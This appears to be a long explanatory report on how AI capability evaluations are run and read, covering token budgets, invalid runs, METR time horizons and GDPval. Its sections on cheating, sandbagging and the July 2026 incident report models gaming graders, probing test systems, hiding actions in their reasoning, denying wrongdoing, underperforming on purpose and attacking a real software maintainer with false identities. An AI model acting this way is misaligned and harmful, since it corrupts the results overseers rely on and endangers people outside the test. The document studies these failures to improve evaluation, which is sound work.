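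Reports also need to specify whether a token limit covers everything the model reads and writes or only what it writes. An agent usually rereads its history at every step. If it takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each, it writes 100,000 tokens but reads about 5 million. A limit of 5 million total tokens would stop it there, while a limit of 5 million output tokens would let it continue for 4,900 more steps. McFadyen and colleagues mix up the two, describing the usual limit for Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another.

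*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) meets several of these requirements. It gives the limit of 100 million tokens and the ten attempts on The Last Ones, and states that the American models ran with their safeguards off. It also explains that Kimi K3's hosting restricted which tests the institutes could run, so their overall estimate for the model comes from a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error. It doesn't say how much work, if any, the institutes did to find a setup that suited Kimi K3, so readers can't tell how much of the gap to the American models a better scaffold would close.

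## Cheating, deliberate underperformance and other invalid results

A report can disclose the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts and still give a misleading score. A model will look more capable than it is if it breaks the rules of a test or remembers the answers from its training data, and less capable if it does badly on purpose.

### Attempts to cheat on AISI's cyber tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI had checked for cheating by July 2026 had tried to cheat on its cyber security tasks. Because these tasks require models to hack simulated systems, AISI didn't count hacking itself as cheating. It counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against its rules, and the model took it as a shortcut to the goal. Models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers other than the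 target or probed the test software for the answer. AISI had not prompted them to cheat, and it doesn't claim that they meant to deceive anyone.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the number of runs as 475 per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* took these rates from AISI's charts:

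| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of two to three points. The difference between the top and bottom of the table would be real, but the order of neighbouring models could easily be luck. The true margins are probably wider, because repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome.

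AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and it thinks training details matter more. If testers don't check for cheating, a model could therefore rank above an equally capable one by cheating more.

CAISI has described two forms of cheating in its tests of agents. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer in a source it shouldn't use, such as a published walkthrough of a puzzle. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task, for example with code that works only for the cases the grader checks. Cutting off internet access helps prevent solution contamination but not grader gaming.

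AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve, and the model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark.

### Finding the cheating in the transcripts

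An agent's transcript records its actions and any written reasoning that the developer makes available. Five models with 475 runs each produce 2,375 transcripts. Reading them at half an hour each would take one person almost 1,200 hours, so AISI had a language model read them and label both whole runs and individual actions.

AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI describes the published rates as lower bounds. If the monitor caught four out of five cheating runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate would be 12.6%/0.8, or about 16%. The estimate of missed cases could be too low, because cheating that people have already identified is probably easier to detect.

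AISI found that asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, although it would be much easier. Constantin writes that most of the models "would not admit they had done anything wrong", which differs a little from AISI's finding that models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge an action, they often described it as allowed, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding. A model that openly reports an action but misjudges the rules is much less worrying than one that hides the action, though relying on either model's verdict would give a tester the wrong score.

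The models' written reasoning was not much better at revealing cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, produced none about the cheating action in 87% of cases. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. Testers therefore have to check what the models did. AISI has released free tools to help with this, including Transect, which lets evaluators check their interpretation of a run against the transcript.

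AISI does not publish scores both with and without the cheating runs. The cheating it detected can't have raised a score by more than the rate in the table. If all of GPT-5.6 Sol's flagged runs had succeeded and AISI had counted them, the model's score would have been 12.6 points too high.

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has "successfully cheated" in those results. By this it means cheating without being caught, so it would be unlikely to know of any such case. The review is still a good reason to trust AISI's scores more than those of a tester who checks only the final answers. But manual review takes time and is sometimes not enough. AISI says cheating "significantly affected" METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

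### How to count an invalid run

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs, and reviewers find that it cheated in 12 of the 60. Its pass rate is 48% if they count those 12 runs as failures, or about 55% (48 of 88) if they exclude them.

Counting the 12 as failures correctly measures how often the model does the task within the rules. This should be the default for an expert-level claim, since a human expert who copied the answer would get no credit either. But the model might have been able to solve some of them without cheating, so 48% may understate its ability.

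Dropping invalid runs is right when the cause is unrelated to the model or the difficulty of the task, such as a server crash. Dropping the 12 runs assumes that they would otherwise have succeeded at the same rate as the remaining 88. Cheating often breaks that assumption, because shortcuts are more useful on tasks that are hard to solve legitimately.

Suppose 50 of the 100 runs were on easy tasks, and the model passed 45 of them without cheating. On the 50 runs with hard tasks, it passed three, cheated in 12 and failed 35. Excluding the runs where it cheated, its success rate on the hard tasks was 3/38, or 8%. At that rate, it would probably have passed about one of the 12 if it had been unable to cheat, for a total of 49%. Dropping the 12 runs gives a score of 48/88, or 55%, which is about six points too high.

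Failed attempts to cheat also complicate the correction. If the model also tried to cheat in eight of its 40 failures, a tester who drops every run with cheating is left with 48 successes in 80 runs, or 60%, the same as the uncorrected score. Reports should therefore include separate counts of the successes and failures that involved cheating.

If a task was impossible, testers should drop it for every model. If they remove only the runs in which a model cheated, a model that failed honestly still gets a zero.

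Keeping the 60% score can even be justified if testers want to know what an attacker could do with the model and the attacker could use the same shortcut, because the shortcut is then part of the danger. This might apply to looking up a published method for exploiting a known flaw, but not to looking up the answer to a puzzle, since real targets don't come with an answer key. When there is time, the best solution is to close the loophole and repeat the 12 runs. The new score will be between 48% and 60%.

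### Answers the model saw in training

Reading transcripts doesn't help much if the model saw the answer during training, which testers call contamination. The model can then produce the answer from memory, and the transcript may look like quick, competent work. Testers usually guard against this by keeping the tasks private, as AISI does, or by writing new ones after the model's training data ends.

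GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench fell from 100% to 39% when OpenAI replaced the original flaws with ones that became public in summer 2026. Memorised answers could explain some or all of the drop, but there are other possible causes.

The newer flaws may have been harder, though a chance difference in difficulty is very unlikely to explain all 61 points. Besides publishing solutions to older flaws, people discuss and document the affected software and write about similar mistakes in other programs. A model that learned from this other material would do better on the older flaws without having memorised any particular attack, much as a human specialist would.

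A model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public could help separate these explanations. Suppose it scored 50% on the original set and 30% on the new one. It couldn't have memorised either set, so the new set would seem to be about 20 points harder. Memorised answers and general familiarity would then account for roughly 41 of Astra's 61 points. This estimate would be much better than a guess, but still crude, because harder questions may not lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by the same amount.

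The 39% score is more useful for predicting how Astra would do against newly discovered flaws, whatever caused the gap. Testers will soon need a new set of flaws, though, because the training data for 2027 models will probably include information about those from summer 2026.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would be more dangerous than cheating if it led a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needed. When researchers told models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and answer everything else normally, the models mostly succeeded.

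Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is difficult to detect. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that tested ten detection methods. One team trained a group of models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods based only on behaviour failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker model well, which is the situation in Mahran's formal argument.

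Extra training on the task worked better. Even a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity is a much smaller problem for measuring a model's ability, because the tester wants the higher score in either case. The bigger obstacle is that AISI often can't retrain the models it tests. Developers can, and they should do so before concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

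In 2025 AISI said it had seen no model sandbag spontaneously in its tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, judging by AISI's own auditing game, a good sandbagger would have looked like an honest, weaker model. The statement also predates every model in the table above. Those models, however, broke rules to get higher scores, and a model trained to score well has little obvious reason to hold back. Sandbagging therefore seems less likely to explain most low scores today than a poor scaffold or a small budget. It deserves more attention where a low score would let a developer avoid stronger safeguards.

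To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognise that it is being tested. AISI found in April 2026 that this may not be hard, when it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

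### When AISI's agents acted against real people

In the most serious invalid runs at AISI, agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations outside the test, causing harm that correcting a score could not fix. This happened between 25 and 28 July 2026, and AISI disclosed it on 4 August. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

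Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 cases. In the worst one, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests, so they had not escaped from their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still went outside the test.

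Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The 21% is not a reliable estimate of the model's underlying rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. Its behaviour may have made the same behaviour more likely in later runs. Ability scores have the same problem, since the usual margins of error assume that attempts don't affect each other, which may not hold when every agent can write to the same internet.

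During the incident, Mythos 5 stated that the people it targeted were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether that belief explained its actions. They resumed the task from a summary, replaced the real internet with a simulator, and edited the summary to add more and more evidence that the targets were real and had nothing to do with the test.

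After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet while working on the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Mistaken belief is therefore a poor explanation for its behaviour. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

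Models' awareness of being tested made the results harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing whether it acts as intended. It might behave worse when it sees no sign of a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. This kind of test may become less informative as models improve.

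A model's claim that "this is only a simulation" can also serve as an excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence. That seems right, since the same claim appeared in Mythos 5's output about real people.

### Testing with less internet access

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of runs and changed how it designs evaluations, and was able to resume most of its testing. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

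These changes were necessary, but they make scores from before and after the incident harder to compare. A model without open internet access can't download tools or look things up as a real attacker would, so its score may understate the danger. But it also can't search for the solution, so its successes are more likely to reflect its own ability. The size of both effects will vary between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, searched for solutions more than the other models in AISI's cheating study, so the restriction removes more of its shortcuts. AISI could measure the overall effect by comparing the same model's scores on the same tasks with no internet access and with a restricted selection of tools and reference material.

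Monitoring again raises the problem of how to count invalid runs. If a monitor stops an agent as soon as it goes outside the task, nobody will know whether the agent would have returned to the intended route and succeeded. Counting such runs as failures may understate the model's ability, while dropping them may overstate it if they occur mostly on hard tasks. Reports on monitored tests should therefore state how many runs the monitor stopped, and on which tasks.

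## METR's time horizon: measuring tasks by how long experts take

Even when every run is valid, readers can't interpret a score unless they know how hard the tasks were. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. This unit lets METR put models from 2019 and 2026 on the same chart, even though tasks easy enough for the 2019 models would be trivial for the 2026 ones. Many people now call this chart "the METR graph". According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

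### How passes and failures become hours

For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks. They fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. The method has four steps:

1. METR gives each task a human time, measured if possible and otherwise estimated.
2. The model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers check for cheating and rescore runs where they find it.
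3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

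Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than four hours, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives σ(−1.2), or about 23%. A success rate of 80% requires σ(x) = 0.8, so x is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 halvings from four hours, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

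So the same model has a horizon of four hours at 50% reliability and 48 minutes at 80%. If β were 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be four hours but the 80% horizon would be about 108 minutes.

A model with a 50% chance of success on four-hour tasks may succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

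### The people METR timed

The human times come mostly from contractors with professional skills in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models. METR asked them to work as fast as they could and paid extra for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

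The people METR timed were skilled but new to the code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might need only 20 minutes, in which case a model with a two-hour horizon would save that person 20 minutes of work. METR's times are probably too long as estimates for experienced employees.

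METR's decision to count only successful attempts makes the times shorter. It takes the geometric mean of those attempts and ignores people who gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third is still working when the eight hours end. METR's figure is √(2 × 3), or about 2.4 hours. Counting the third person as having taken eight hours would raise it to about 3.6 hours, which would still be too low because that person hadn't finished.

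METR left out people's failed attempts because they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these failures, which raised models' estimated time horizons by 28–47%.

The times are also noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks rely most on estimates. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more.

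### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. METR also changed its testing software. It then estimated some of the same models again:

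| Model | Original horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The models were the same, so the changes in their estimated time horizons, including GPT-5's 55% increase, came from the tasks, the software and chance. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but they were lower for older models and higher for newer ones. This made progress look faster, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

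In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March, it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours (5.3 to 66). METR then estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more (8.5 to 55), and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

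METR published a new task suite in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) kept the time horizon but added much longer tasks and some that a computer can't grade. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about version 1.1, had already estimated about the same growth rate and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures show no sign of one.

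If a working week is 40 hours, the result is also at the high end of what Cotra, a METR employee, expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she recalls forecasting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If METR's staff consistently overestimate how long such work takes, the true horizon could be two or three days instead of a working week.

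Models did less well on the ungraded tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The bar was presumably lower than METR's standard for using an evaluation in its own work. There are few of these tasks, and METR's Matt Putz called them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

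### Why the intervals widened

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model succeeded at most of the tasks. To locate the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, but the version 1.1 suite had few tasks longer than eight hours and none longer than 30.

METR calculates its 95% intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, allowing repeats, and fitting the curve again each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Some samples leave out most of the long tasks that a strong model failed, so the fitted curve falls very slowly and may cross 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. For this reason, the interval for Opus 4.6 has an upper limit of 66 hours, although the tasks take 30 hours at most.

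The lower limit is more informative, because the model's many successes at shorter tasks support it. Readers can be fairly confident that Opus 4.6's horizon on this kind of task was more than about five hours, but the upper limit reflects the lack of long tasks more than the model's ability. Adding long tasks brings the upper limit closer to the estimate. Opus 4.5's upper limit was 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the original suite and 2.3 times with version 1.1.

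### METR's test of its modelling assumptions

In March, METR removed a mistaken term from its calculation that had made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, the error had moved the 50% point towards longer tasks, and correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That month METR also examined how much its other choices mattered.

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks of under 15 minutes. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now better. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose, as expected, almost doubling to over two hours.

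METR tried several other changes:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Treating no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

The gap between Opus 4.6's results on public tasks and its lower results on private ones came almost entirely from a few machine learning problems that suit the model. METR takes this as an example of how much a handful of tasks can change an estimate. Training on the public tasks could also produce such a gap, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

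METR notes that the results generally stay within its published intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is not very reassuring. Almost all the changes lower the estimate. With the usual curve, the private tasks and the correction for noise, Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours and 20 minutes. Five to ten hours is probably a better guess than 12.

The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter relative to the easy ones and the growth in horizons look slower than it is.

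Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that doublings of the time horizon are not all equally difficult. He refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, so part of the rapid growth between 2023 and early 2025 fell within this easier range, while later growth was above it.

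### Whether the method underestimates models

The argument that METR's time horizons are too short starts from how METR treats human failures. METR predicts a model's success on a task from how long the task took the people who completed it, but many people failed. If half the experts who try a task fail, a model that completes it half the time has matched them, but METR still bases the task's length only on the experts who succeeded.

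A second argument is that scores depend on how METR runs the models. When it moved to new testing software, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly lower. Better scaffolds or larger token budgets might raise other models' scores, and AISI found that higher token limits did so in cyber security. METR does check whether each model had enough tokens. Its 80% horizons are probably also too short, because noise in the human times and rare mistakes on easy tasks lower them. Fitting other curve shapes raised them by up to 100%.

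However, noise in the human times probably makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks it lists as longest, because the highest of many noisy measurements tend to be too high. Correcting for noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, while counting human failures raised horizons by 28–47%. The two corrections come from different analyses and can't simply be combined, but they are of similar size and may largely cancel out.

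Models may also be unusually good at the kind of tasks METR used. METR points out that AI companies can train models on any work that a computer can grade, and that almost all of its tasks were of this kind. It is hard to tell, then, whether METR's 50% horizons are too long or too short for clean, self-contained tasks, but they are almost certainly too long as a guide to everyday work.

### How people misread the number

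One of the original paper's main authors has listed common misunderstandings of time horizons. Several matter to anyone who wants to use the number:

- A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for five hours. It refers to human time, and models that complete a task usually do so several times faster than people.
- It isn't precise. The author had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, so there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.
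- It doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer.
- It doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. A model might need help half as often but fail in ways that take longer to fix.

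Publishing a 99% horizon would address the fourth problem, but METR can't measure one. It would need about 300 very varied and almost faultless tasks in each range of lengths. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible to pass, even a flawless model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

Horizons of months or years are harder still to interpret. People usually do projects of that length with colleagues and get feedback as they go, but METR's original suite had no tasks in which the model works with a person. METR also does not count a list of separate short problems as one long task. It treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up.

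### What happens in real software work

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do tasks their own employees assign. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do. At 80% success, he puts the real-world horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

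The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong by that factor. Naam estimated the longer horizons in his comparison from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks, not from METR's measurements. The tasks also differ, because employees know their own code, and a job that takes one of them 16 minutes might take METR's contractors a few hours. Still, the gap suggests that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do a day of an employee's work. OpenAI says its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on those in METR's original suite.

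METR also studied real work in a 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR allowed AI tools on a random half of the tasks. The developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys about time saved.

This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools dated from early 2025. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI, so the tasks left in the experiment were likely to be those where AI helps least. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* mentions another approach, automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This needs no group working without AI, but someone must estimate how long the work would have taken a person.

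METR also asked the maintainers of software projects whether they would accept AI-written code that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. Maintainers rejected about half of it, for reasons such as poor quality or ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Passing the tests therefore doesn't mean the work is finished. The rejections don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, though, since a human developer would normally get the maintainer's comments and try again.

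The most recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range about 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Some news reports went slightly further and attributed the whole doubling to AI.

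This assessment doesn't contradict the 2025 trial, which used much older models and measured individual developers rather than a company's overall progress. The assessment is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### AISI's horizons for cyber tasks

AISI has used the same method in cyber security, measuring horizons at an 80% success rate and limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI used measured expert times for just over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

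AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

AISI has even less data on long tasks than METR. Only six of its tasks took eight hours or more, the longest took 12, and AISI had few timed attempts by experts at any of them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

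AISI kept the limit so it could still compare models. As a result, its horizons partly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens. A new model that was no more capable than its predecessor but needed half as many tokens would get a longer horizon. Using fewer tokens would help an attacker who pays for computing, but it wouldn't mean the model could carry out longer attacks.

AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. This is close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, which is some evidence that rapid growth isn't limited to one set of tasks. The similarity doesn't make either group's longest horizons more reliable, because both groups had few long tasks and few experts timed on them.

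## Paid professional work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

METR's tasks mostly have results that a computer can check, but a good deal of paid work doesn't. Two tests from autumn 2025 therefore have people compare an AI model's finished work with a professional's. In OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat the professional in nearly half of the comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional in 2.5% of projects.

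### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers, pharmacists and concierges. It draws them from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, taking up to five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified every task in the US Department of Labor's descriptions of the occupations as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

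OpenAI then recruited experts with at least four years of experience in the occupation and an average of 14. It accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. The experts based their tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work that serves as the human baseline. At least three reviewers, and five on average, checked each task.

The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and bases its scores on these. Outsiders can therefore repeat the test, but newer models may have trained on the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues give the average task length as seven hours in one place and 8.6 or 9.5 in others. The median is four or five hours.

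### Nine verdicts on one task

One of OpenAI's experts, an industrial engineer, described redesign tasks that came with precise drawings and involved practical matters such as walking distances. For such a task, one engineer writes the request, attaches the drawings and produces a new layout. The model produces its own layout from the same request and drawings. Another industrial engineer then ranks the two layouts without being told which is which and explains the choice. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

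The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task. Suppose the model wins three, ties two and loses four. Its win-or-tie rate, which OpenAI uses in its headlines, is 5/9, or 56%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 44%, and counting only wins gives 33%. A headline could correctly say that the model "matched or beat" the expert most of the time, even though the expert won more often than the model.

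Counting ties also changes what parity looks like. If a share t of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers each win (1 − t)/2 of them, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

When 10% of comparisons are ties, a model matches an expert if it wins or ties 55% of them, so a 50% threshold for parity is too low.

### GDPval scores since 2025

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate in OpenAI's paper, at 47.6%. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, again with human judges. That means GPT-5.2 won more comparisons than it lost, unless more than about 40% were ties.

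OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports several tests of professional work but doesn't mention GDPval. OpenAI may have left it out because high scores had made the test less useful, but an independent result suggests that Astra's score might also have been unflattering. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA v2, and placed Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

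Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess. On the usual scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a comparison with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

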